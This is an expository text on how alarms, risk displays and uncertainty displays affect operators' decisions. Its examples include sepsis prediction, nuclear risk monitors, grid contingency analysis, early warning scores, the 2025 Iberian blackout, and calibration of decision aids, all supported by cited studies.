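An ordinary alarm sounds the same whether a reading is just over the threshold or far above it. In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which give different signals depending on how likely a real problem is. The original pump monitor could show a red alert for readings above the much higher threshold in the table and a yellow alert for readings between the two thresholds. About 37% of the red alerts would be true, compared with fewer than 1% of the yellow ones. An operator could investigate red alerts at once and leave yellow ones for the next routine inspection.

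Graded alerts have often done better than binary ones in the laboratory. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that people made the fewest wrong decisions with a four-stage system (three levels of alert plus an all-clear signal), more with a three-stage system and the most with a binary alarm.

In a later experiment at the same laboratory, however, an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold worked better than both graded systems. Participants could not check whether an alert was true. With the higher threshold, 69% of alerts were true, compared with 43% at the usual lower setting, and participants responded to them consistently. They missed the fewest real problems overall, even though the alarm itself missed more. Most people with the four-stage system ignored its lowest level of warning, so it worked much like an ordinary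 alarm with a higher threshold. The experiment shows that accepting more false alarms to avoid misses can lead to more misses overall, though this may not carry over to rare faults, because real problems made up 30% of the cases.

Stating a likelihood can also give a system too much authority. In Spain and Bliss (2009), *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, 41 students searched radar images for a target with an aid that stated its confidence as 25%, 50% or 75%. They reported a target more often as the confidence rose, which was sensible because targets were more common when the aid was more confident. But when the images were poor and the aid was 50% confident, their decisions also depended on how the aid had been described, although the description gave them no information about the image. Students who had read that it was an advanced "expert" system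 reported a target in 68% of the images that had none, compared with 58% for students who had read that it was obsolete.

Designers also have to decide which figure about a detector's reliability to give people. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested this in *Not all information is equal*, with 60 participants at the University of Michigan. Participants steered simulated drones while looking for threats in photographs. They could see only one task at a time, so they had to leave the steering task to check the photographs. Each participant worked with a less reliable and a more reliable threat detector, and was given the same type of figure for both. The figures below are for the less reliable detector, with the share of the times it gave no alert that participants accepted this without checking.

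| What participants learned | Figures given | Silences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 54% of alerts and 92% of silences are correct | 84% |
| Overall success | 74% of all responses are correct | 47% |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | Detects 87% of threats; stays silent in 69% of cases without one | 38% |

Participants who learned the hit and correct rejection rates steered worst and had the lowest total scores. Those rates describe how the detector responds when a threat is or isn't present, but an operator needs to know how likely a threat is given the detector's response. Working that out requires the base rate, which participants had to estimate, and a calculation most people find difficult. Predictive values state this likelihood directly, and participants who learned them relied on the detector much better than those who learned the overall figure, though their total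 scores were not significantly higher.

None of the three types of figure significantly changed compliance. Participants checked most alerts whatever they had learned, partly because some found the steering boring. Predictive values change with the base rate, so a figure from one hospital ward may be badly wrong for another.

### A sepsis alert in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning a patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than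 a patient without it, compared with 50% from guessing. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

These results were much worse than Epic's own. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis used billing codes to define the onset of sepsis differently, but wasn't wrong. The model also used antibiotic orders as evidence, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. When other researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

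Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better at every site. The table shows its results with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

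| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | False-alarm rate | Alerted patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

At MetroHealth, the model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, and its false-alarm rate was a third of the rate in Oregon. But a larger share of alerted patients in Oregon had sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

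The table counts each patient once, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold triggered an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would cut the number substantially but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong and colleagues also had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients became septic within the first hour, before a blood count the model needs was available.

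*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. No more than half of the alerts were true at any threshold.

The 2021 assessment is therefore out of date for hospitals that have switched, although more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. Neither of the 2026 studies measured how clinicians responded to the alerts or whether patients did better. According to Dutta and colleagues, only one study has linked Epic's model to better outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a health system introduced alerts based on the model. However, the researchers identified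 sepsis from billing codes, and staff who had become more aware of sepsis may simply have recorded more mild cases.

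## Showing risk: what could happen and how soon

A display can show a plant's condition correctly and still leave the operator unaware of how close the plant is to trouble. Risk displays estimate what could happen next, using up to four quantities: the likelihood of an event, the severity of its consequences, the margin left before a limit, and the time left to act.

The feed tank described earlier has a margin of 15 cubic metres and will be full in 30 minutes. Both figures come from measurements and arithmetic, and a display can show the margin as a gap below a limit line and the time as a countdown. Estimating the likelihood of a spill requires a model. Suppose operators fail to deal with such an upset one time in ten, and the automatic trip behind them fails one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, one upset in 1,000 ends in a spill. If a spill costs €2 million, the average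 cost per upset is €2,000. The operator still needs the separate figures, because a one-in-1,000 chance of a spill calls for different action when the tank will be full in half a minute rather than half an hour.

### Critical safety functions

During the accident at Three Mile Island, no display showed the operators whether the core was being cooled. The NRC afterwards required US reactors to have a safety parameter display system, which groups a small set of readings so that a crew can quickly judge the plant's safety. The requirement covers five functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping the cooling system intact, controlling radioactivity and keeping the containment sound. A core that loses its cooling will overheat whatever the cause, so a crew can respond before finding the fault.

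Plants designed by Westinghouse use a decision tree for each safety function. In the tree for core cooling, the main test is the temperature of the water or steam leaving the core. Above 1,200°F (about 650°C), the function's status turns red, and the crew must switch from their current procedure to the one for restoring cooling. Orange means a severe threat, yellow an abnormal condition and green a satisfied function. If several functions are red, the crew addresses them in a fixed order that begins with stopping the nuclear reaction.

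There is good evidence that crews need this kind of check. In 1984 David Woods analysed 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 experienced nuclear crews. The crews caught about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their misdiagnoses, which were found only when someone outside the crew intervened. A cooling function shown in red gives a crew with the wrong diagnosis a reason to doubt it. There is weaker evidence that the displays improve decisions. When the NRC reviewed the systems at 57 reactors in 1989, it judged their design but did not measure whether crews handled emergencies better with them.

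The colours show how badly a function is threatened now, but not how long the crew has before it gets worse. They also depend on power and accurate instruments. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami cut the power and the safety parameter displays failed. That evening, workers got a reading from Unit 1 that showed the water 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. According to later analyses, the fuel was probably already exposed and melting.

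### Nuclear risk monitors

A risk monitor is software that estimates how vulnerable a reactor is, given which equipment is currently out of service. It uses a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the events that could start an accident and the combinations of failures that would turn each one into core damage. For each combination, the software multiplies the yearly frequency of the starting event by the probabilities of the failures, then adds the results to get the core-damage frequency.

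Suppose this comes to 1 in 100,000 per year. A small part of it comes from an event expected once in 250 years, after which the core needs at least one of two pumps. Each pump fails one time in 100, so both fail one time in 10,000, and the contribution is 0.004 × 0.0001, or 0.04 in 100,000 per year. If the plant takes one pump out for maintenance, the core depends on the other, and the contribution rises a hundredfold to 4 in 100,000. The total is now about 5 in 100,000 per year. Over a seven-day outage, the added risk is

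(5 − 1) ÷ 100,000 × 7 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.0000008, or 8 in 10 million.

US industry guidance treats an added risk below one in a million as acceptable under normal work controls. If the added risk is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the plant should take precautions, such as protecting the remaining pump from other work. This outage would pass one in a million after about nine days, so a repair that overran by three days would require these precautions.

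The accumulated figure can hide a short period of high risk. Eight hours at a core-damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year adds about 9 in 10 million, almost the same as the pump outage, but the risk per hour is 20 times as high. The guidance therefore also calls for careful consideration before a plant enters any condition above 1 in 1,000 per year.

Risk monitors change decisions. In 2007 the NRC allowed the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, to calculate how long equipment could stay out of service instead of following fixed limits. Under the method that US plants now use, the allowed time ends when the added risk reaches one in 100,000, or after 30 days if that comes sooner. For the pump in the example, the calculation gives 91 days, so the 30-day cap applies. Traditional rules often allow 72 hours for part of an emergency cooling system. The extra time may mean better repairs or fewer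 hurried shutdowns, but core damage is too rare for anyone to measure whether the monitors have made accidents less likely.

Many of the models leave out fires, floods or earthquakes, or treat them crudely. The example also assumes that the pumps fail independently. If the first pump is out because of a defect that the second may share, the second might fail one time in ten. The core-damage frequency would then be about 41 in 100,000 per year, but a monitor that records only "one pump out" would still show 5 in 100,000.

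### Contingency analysis on power grids

Grid operators usually follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single major component. Contingency analysis software checks this by simulation. It estimates the present flows and voltages, then recalculates them with each line, transformer and generator removed, one at a time. It compares the results with the limits and ranks the losses by how badly they would break a limit.

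Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 500 megawatts, carry 350 megawatts each. All three are at 70% of their limit and look safe. If one fails, the other two have to carry 525 megawatts each, or 105% of their limit. The operator should reduce the total flow from 1,050 megawatts to 1,000 or less while all three lines still work.

Operators act on predictions of what could happen if a component fails. According to the Spanish government's report on the 2025 Iberian blackout, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, limited renewable generation in Extremadura at 10:11 on the morning of the blackout to prevent an overload if a component failed. The overload did not happen, but nobody can tell from one case whether it would have happened without the limit.

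The results help only if operators look at them. In September 2011 a blackout cut power to about 2.7 million customers in the American Southwest and northern Mexico. The federal inquiry found that 44 minutes before the line failure that started the blackout, software at the Imperial Irrigation District, a California utility, had shown that losing one of two transformers would overload the other until it disconnected. The operator was not monitoring these results. Both transformers disconnected during the cascade of failures.

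The number of simulations required limits what the analysis can cover. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses but 499,500 possible pairs, so operators usually check only selected combinations. The basic calculation finds where flows and voltages would settle after a loss, so it can miss a collapse that happens before they settle. Separate dynamic studies check for such collapses. According to EPRI, a US electricity research institute, these automated tools typically run every five or ten minutes, or when an event triggers them.

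### Early warning scores in hospitals

Hospital wards face a similar problem when a patient is getting worse but no single reading is extreme. An early warning score is the sum of points given to each vital sign according to how far it is from normal. Hospitals across Britain's National Health Service use NEWS2, the version that the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. The table applies it to two imaginary patients.

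| Measurement | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 97% | 0 |
| Receiving extra oxygen | No | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 | 1 | 88 | 3 |
| Pulse | 95 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.3°C | 1 | 36.8°C | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | | 6 |

A NEWS2 total of 5 or 6 triggers an urgent review, and a total of 7 or more triggers an emergency response. Two patients with the same total may have different problems, such as an infection and internal bleeding. A nurse can use the total to decide whether to call for help, but the doctor who responds needs the individual readings. NEWS2 partly allows for this by requiring a review whenever any one measurement scores 3.

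The scores predict deterioration well. Smith and colleagues (2013) tested the original version on 198,755 sets of observations. A set taken in the 24 hours before a death, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer to intensive care had an 87% chance of scoring higher than a set that wasn't followed by any of these events.

It is less clear that early warning scores save lives. In the EPOCH trial, Parshuram and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 21 hospitals either to use a paediatric score on their children's wards or to continue as usual, and followed 144,539 patients. There were 1.93 deaths per 1,000 discharges with the score and 1.56 without it, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Late transfers to intensive care, in which a child was already critically ill, were less common with the score, at 0.50 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 0.84.

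Results were more encouraging at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California, where software calculated a more complex score every hour. Nurses at a remote centre screened the alerts and telephoned the ward. Escobar and colleagues (2020) found that patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals not yet using the system. The hospitals adopted the system in stages rather than at random, and the study cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the extra nurses. Together, the two studies may mean that a score helps when somebody has the time and the duty to act on it.

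These scores also don't show whether a patient is getting better or worse. A total of 4 looks the same whether the patient scored 0 an hour ago or is recovering from an 8.

### Displays that predict a trend

A predictive display extends a trend into the future. The simplest version divides the remaining margin by the current rate of change, as in the feed tank example, but that rate is hard to estimate. Suppose a level is 9 percentage points below its limit and rising by 0.5 points a minute, and each reading can be wrong by 0.2. Two readings a minute apart could imply any rate from 0.1 to 0.9, so the display might predict that the level will reach its limit in anywhere from 10 to 90 minutes. Readings ten minutes apart narrow the rate to between 0.46 and 0.54, but they also make the display slow to react if the level starts rising faster. The next section covers how to show this range of predictions.

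A straight-line projection is also wrong if the trend curves or a controller is about to respond. More elaborate displays run a fast simulation from the present state to show where the current control settings will take the process. This is most useful where the controls act slowly, because an operator may otherwise make a second adjustment before seeing the result of the first.

In *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface*, Yin, Wickens and colleagues (2015) had 50 people with no professional experience run a simulated mixing process. Four groups saw predictions, each at a different level of precision, and a fifth saw none. More precise predictions generally helped more, but an intermediate level gave the best overall results. Drews and colleagues (2006) found that anaesthetists, who also work with delayed effects, controlled a simulated patient's anaesthesia better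 with a display of past, present and predicted drug concentrations. Both experiments support showing predictions when the model behind them is right, but they provide little evidence about faults that make the model wrong.

### Colours that rank risks wrongly

Many risk displays reduce their results to a colour. A risk matrix does this with a grid of likelihood against consequence. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can rank risks in the wrong order.

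Suppose a risk matrix treats a likelihood below 10% a year as low and a loss below €1 million as minor. It colours low-likelihood losses green if they are minor and yellow if they are major.

| Hazard | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Colour | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump seal failure | 9% | €900,000 | Green | €81,000 |
| Pipe rupture | 0.1% | €2 million | Yellow | €2,000 |

The matrix ranks the pipe above the seal, although the seal costs 40 times as much on average. The pipe's loss is only about twice as large, which hardly justifies ranking it first, even if a company reasonably gives large losses extra weight. Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can do worse than chance when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, as is common in industrial plants.

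The alarm priorities described earlier often come from a similar grid, and any colour band has the same problem near its edges. In the pump example, the risk from a nine-day outage falls just below one in a million and the risk from a ten-day outage just above it, though the two differ by only 11%. Colours still direct attention quickly. Showing the underlying number and its largest contributors beside the colour takes little effort and lets an operator see when two risks in different bands are practically equal.

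### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. The official reports suggest that operators could see the voltage well enough but could not see clearly how close the grid was to losing voltage control.

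Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Some generators absorb it, and so do shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators can connect to the grid.

CSN (2026), Spain's nuclear regulator, says voltage fluctuations were visible that morning and that Red Eléctrica took measures against them. According to La Moncloa's report, the swings grew from about 10:30, and several companies contacted the control centre to ask about them. The voltage still stayed below the 435-kilovolt upper limit on the main 400-kilovolt network. Power and voltage oscillated across the grid shortly after noon and again at 12:19. Operators cut exports and connected more lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. They asked for another power station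 that could control voltage, but the fastest one available in the south needed 90 minutes to start. At 12:30 the voltage was between 410 and 420 kilovolts and falling.

It began to rise everywhere at 12:32. At the Olmedilla substation, it went from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds. A straight-line prediction at that point would have given the operators

(435 − 428) ÷ (15 ÷ 57) ≈ 27 seconds

before the limit. In reality there was no time left. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of overvoltage on the generators' side, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation along with the reactive power those plants had been absorbing. The voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the final report, explains that the rules required some plants to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, the same level that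 the grid could reach in operation. Some plants had also set their protection to act below the required level. A display of the margin to 435 kilovolts would therefore have shown room that did not exist.

The operators also lacked a real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied, according to pv magazine's account of the final report. This gap would have been a more useful measure of risk than voltage, because a grid can hold a normal voltage while using up its means of controlling it. Grid operators also do not receive live readings from generating units below 1 megawatt. These units accounted for about 317 of the 525 megawatts lost in scattered small amounts just before the Granada failure, according to figures cited in *INFORME DE RECOMENDACIONES Y MEDIDAS PROPUESTAS A RAÍZ DEL INCIDENTE ELÉCTRICO* (2026) by CNMC, Spain's energy regulator.

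The planning calculations had a similar gap. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) says that its daily calculations always assumed that generators met their obligations, so they could not warn operators when generators did not. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows that several generators' reactive power did not follow its target as closely as the rule required. Red Eléctrica (2026) denies that any breach or conduct of its own caused the blackout, and the expert panel did not assign liability.

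Some warning was available without new instruments. EPRI notes that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025, after one became unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it. Operators had also disconnected eight shunt reactors between 12:04 and 12:24, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down, and connected only five between 12:26 and 12:28. At 12:32 about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was in use, according to ENTSO-E. Operators had no time to connect the rest, which needed manual switching.

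The panel recommended indicators that detect a weakened grid before an incident. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) says the panel reasoned that such a warning could create urgency to act early, and that it also wanted visible reactive reserves and suitable alarm settings. A display of those reserves might have helped in the ten minutes before 12:32, when operators still had reactors to connect. After that, the grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds, so the whole collapse could have happened between two scheduled runs of a contingency analysis. The panel recommended switching the reactors automatically when voltage rises that fast.

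## Showing uncertainty in readings, forecasts and advice

Operators can be unsure about what is happening now, what will happen next, and whether a computer's advice is right. Suppose a transmission line can safely carry 500 megawatts. The meter reads 440, but it may be off by 2%, or about 9 megawatts. Software forecasts an evening peak of 450, but changes in demand or wind could easily raise or lower that by 50. A diagnostic program lists a failed generator nearby as the cause of the rising flow, with 70% confidence.

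Each of these doubts calls for a different response. The operator can compare the meter with the one at the other end of the line, wait for a newer forecast, or phone the power station to ask whether the generator is running. A single reliability score for the whole display would not help the operator choose among them.

Readings also become less certain with age. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, describes this problem with the ground-based radar images that private pilots use to avoid storms. The images reach the cockpit five to seven minutes late and refresh every five to seven minutes, so they can be 14 minutes old, but pilots typically treat them as live. A storm moving at 30 knots covers 7 nautical miles in 14 minutes, about a third of the 20 miles the FAA recommends keeping from hazardous weather.

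In *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather* (2005), Bliss, Fallon and colleagues gave 15 two-pilot crews a ground-based weather picture and a simulation of the aircraft's own radar. When the two conflicted, the crews trusted the onboard radar more but still used the ground-based picture to understand the wider weather.

Forecasts can also have uncertainty that their figures don't include. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) distinguish direct uncertainty, which can be expressed as a probability or a range, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the knowledge behind the forecast. Software may estimate a 16% chance of overloading the line, but an operator should give that figure less weight if nobody has tested the model in weather like today's.

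### When the spread decides the action

Suppose that reducing the flow on the line in advance costs 10, and an overload costs 100 in the same units. The precaution costs 10 whatever happens. Doing nothing costs 100 multiplied by the probability of an overload, on average. The operator should therefore act whenever

probability of the accident > cost of the precaution ÷ cost of the accident = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%.

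This is the cost-loss rule, which assumes that the precaution always works. If the precaution prevented only half of overloads, the threshold would rise to 20%.

The table shows two forecasts with the same middle value. Both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 20 and 50 megawatts.

| What a display could show | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Middle value | 450 MW | 450 MW |
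| Range with a 50% chance of containing the peak | 437–463 MW | 416–484 MW |
| Range with an 80% chance of containing the peak | 424–476 MW | 386–514 MW |
| Chance of exceeding 500 MW | 0.6% | 16% |
| 50 simulated paths | Usually none above 500 MW | About 8 above 500 MW |
| Plot of 20 dots | None above 500 MW | 3 above 500 MW |
| Average cost of doing nothing | 0.6 | 16 |

The operator should leave the flow unchanged for the narrow forecast and reduce it for the wide one. A display showing only the middle value would make the two situations look identical. The 50% range would help little, because it stays below the limit in both cases. The 80% range suits this decision because the peak has a 10% chance of exceeding its upper end, and 10% is the threshold for acting. The operator can therefore check whether the upper end is over 500.

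People often fail to follow the cost-loss rule, and LeClerc (2014) offers some psychological reasons in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. A precaution is a certain loss, and people tend to gamble when all their options are losses. They can do the opposite when the larger loss is unlikely. But people also tend to judge rare events as less likely when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. An operator who reduced the flow every time the chance of overload was 16% would do so unnecessarily about five times out of six, and might well stop reducing it.

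### Road salt and bus times

*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) reports three experiments in which participants played the manager of a company that salts a town's roads. In each of 120 trials, they saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decided whether to salt. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a freezing night brought a much larger penalty. Participants learned the actual temperature straight away, and their pay depended on their results.

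Some participants saw only a single forecast temperature. Others also saw an estimate of the uncertainty, a recommendation on whether to salt, or both. Those who saw uncertainty estimates salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not, though their decisions still fell short of the best possible. They also trusted the forecasts more. Adding a recommendation did not improve decisions, whether or not participants also saw an uncertainty estimate.

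These results are good evidence that people without training can use uncertainty estimates, and that giving them only the forecaster's conclusion may leave out useful information. But the participants made the same decision 120 times with immediate feedback. A grid operator may face a serious overload only a few times in a career, and so has much less chance to learn from experience how to respond to a 16% risk.

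A dot plot divides a forecast into equally likely outcomes and draws each as a dot. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance, so an operator who should act when the chance of exceeding a limit is above 10% should act if more than two dots lie beyond that limit. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested such plots with people who were rewarded for good decisions about when to leave for a bus, weighing time spent waiting against the risk of missing it.

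People who saw plots of 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty information. Their decisions were also more consistent. Fernandes and colleagues found that a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the bus will have arrived by each moment, worked nearly as well. Both did better than text. How well text worked depended on which probability it stated, just as the 50% and 80% ranges in the table suit different decisions. A dot plot lets each person count the dots for their own threshold, but it takes up space and operators need time to count. A plain percentage may therefore be better when everyone has the same threshold and faces the same consequences.

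### How people misread uncertainty

People can mistake a forecast range for a statement of what will definitely happen. Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn found in 2013 that some people took the two ends of a temperature range for the day's high and the night's low, even with a key explaining the range. A grid operator could read "386–514 MW", an 80% range for the evening's peak flow, as the evening's lowest and highest flows. The operator could also treat the ends as firm limits, although the peak will fall outside the range one time in five. A label such as "one chance in ten of exceeding 514 MW" would make both mistakes less likely.

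Psychologists long recommended frequencies, such as "9 out of 10", over percentages. But in an experiment by Joslyn and Nichols that Parmar describes, people understood high-wind warnings better with "90% chance" than with a frequency. The earlier studies had mostly asked people to work out a probability themselves, which is a different task from using one a forecaster supplies. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, consider the evidence for frequencies inconclusive.

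Words leave more room for interpretation than numbers. One cockpit radar system labels some storm cells "possibly hazardous" without giving a probability. If one pilot takes this to mean 5% and another takes it to mean 30%, both could follow the cost-loss rule and make opposite decisions. Words are reasonable when no one can justify a numerical estimate, but if the system has calculated a probability, designers have little reason to leave it off the display.

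The US National Hurricane Center's forecast cone marks where the centre of a storm is likely to go, and it widens because the forecast becomes less certain with time. Many people think the widening cone shows the storm growing. Forecasters can instead show an ensemble, which they make by running a model many times with slightly different starting conditions and drawing every resulting path. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) compared the two kinds of map in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*. People who saw ensembles were less likely to mistake uncertainty for size. However, they expected more damage at a place if one of the drawn paths happened to cross it, even though the exact position of any single path means very little.

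An operator looking at 50 simulated paths for the transmission line could make the same mistake by focusing on the one that climbs highest. A label beside the picture giving the share of paths that cross the limit would help.

### Submarine officers and air traffic staff

Professionals already know that their information is uncertain, so they have less to learn from a display that shows it. Submarine officers are a good test of this. A submarine usually listens without sending out sound, so its officers can tell the direction of another vessel but not its distance, speed or course. Several combinations of distance, speed and course can fit the same sounds, and officers manoeuvre their own boat to narrow down the possibilities.

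In *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994) compared a drawing of uncertainty with a verbal description in four simulated problems. The drawing led to better estimates of distance only when the ocean was noisy and the system modelled the conditions properly.

Twenty years later, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, asked 15 US Navy officers to decide when they knew a vessel's position well enough to hit it with a torpedo. Each officer handled one problem with the possible solutions listed in a table and another with them drawn on maps and plots. The chance of a hit was 80% with the drawings and 62% with the table. All the officers taught at the Navy's submarine school, but only seven taught the skills this task required. Those seven hit 84% of the time, and the format made no difference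 to them. The other eight did much better with the drawings than with the table, hitting 75% of the time with the drawings.

The researchers' explanation is that a table forces people to turn numbers into a mental picture, which experts do easily. The officers' comments as they worked fit this explanation, since they showed more mental effort with the table. But the drawings also covered possibilities that the table left out, so format was not the only difference. The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because the paper counts 37 hits and misses, although 15 officers with two problems each should have produced 30.

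Operators who know that information is uncertain may still fail to allow for this in their decisions. Parmar cites research by Gibbons, Holst and Jonsson, which found that staff who manage air traffic understood that weather forecasts contain errors but did not manage to take this into account when making decisions.

### An icing aid that showed its confidence

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse. A later section covers an icing experiment that compared ways of giving pilots advice.

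*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether pilots use an icing aid better when they can see its confidence. The aid, a neural network, helped pilots detect and handle ice. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other 15 saw its current confidence, updated continually, with the recent trend.

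Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals may be the most useful finding, because a pilot who sees the aid's confidence fall has reason to suspect the diagnosis while there is still time to try the other recovery.

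An overall accuracy figure doesn't warn operators when an aid is likely to be wrong, because it averages over easy and hard cases. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes an extreme example, in which 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with help from an aid. The aid was always right in clear air, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, and it was right 50% of the time overall. Anyone who relied on the overall figure in all conditions would have trusted the aid too little in clear air and too much in fog.

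*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* (Marusich, Files and colleagues) describes evidence that people's trust in a system can lag well behind changes in its reliability, and that failures affect trust more than successes do.

McGuirl and Sarter's experiment is among the best evidence for showing operators an aid's confidence, because the participants were professional pilots and the researchers counted stalls as well as asking for opinions. But icing occurred far more often in the experiment than in ordinary flying, so the pilots were ready for it. The benefit also depends on a confidence figure that tracks the aid's actual performance, which many AI systems do not produce.

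### Calibration and the Brier score

An aid is well calibrated if the events to which it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. To check this, an engineer groups a large number of the aid's predictions by probability and counts how often the predicted events happened in each group.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

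Here a cautious aid and an overconfident one each give the probability of a fault in five machines.

| Fault? | Cautious aid | Squared error | Overconfident aid | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| No | 70% | 0.49 | 100% | 1 |
| No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| No | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.118 | | 0.200 |

Both aids give probabilities on the correct side of 50% for four machines and on the wrong side for the third. The overconfident aid scores slightly better on the four but much worse on the third, because squaring the errors makes confident mistakes count heavily. For rare events, however, a low score is weak evidence that an aid forecasts well. A program that always says 0% scores almost perfectly, like the pump monitor that never sounded but was right 99.9% of the time. Engineers therefore compare an aid's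 score with that of a simple forecast that always gives the average rate.

Parmar used the Brier score to find out how accurate a storm aid needs to be. Participants judged whether simulated flights would stay at least 20 nautical miles from hazardous weather for the next 45 minutes. All four groups saw radar pictures, and three also saw the probability that the route would come too close. The aids for these three groups had Brier scores of 0.17, 0.09 and 0.04, where a lower score is more accurate. The aid that scored 0.17 matched what meteorologists could achieve at the time.

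The 324 students made better decisions and stated their confidence more accurately when the aid was more accurate. Students with radar alone scored about 0.25 on confidence, no better than if they had said 50% every time. Students with an aid still scored worse than the aid itself, so they were not using all the information it gave them. Only 21 pilots took part, too few to show whether professionals would do the same.

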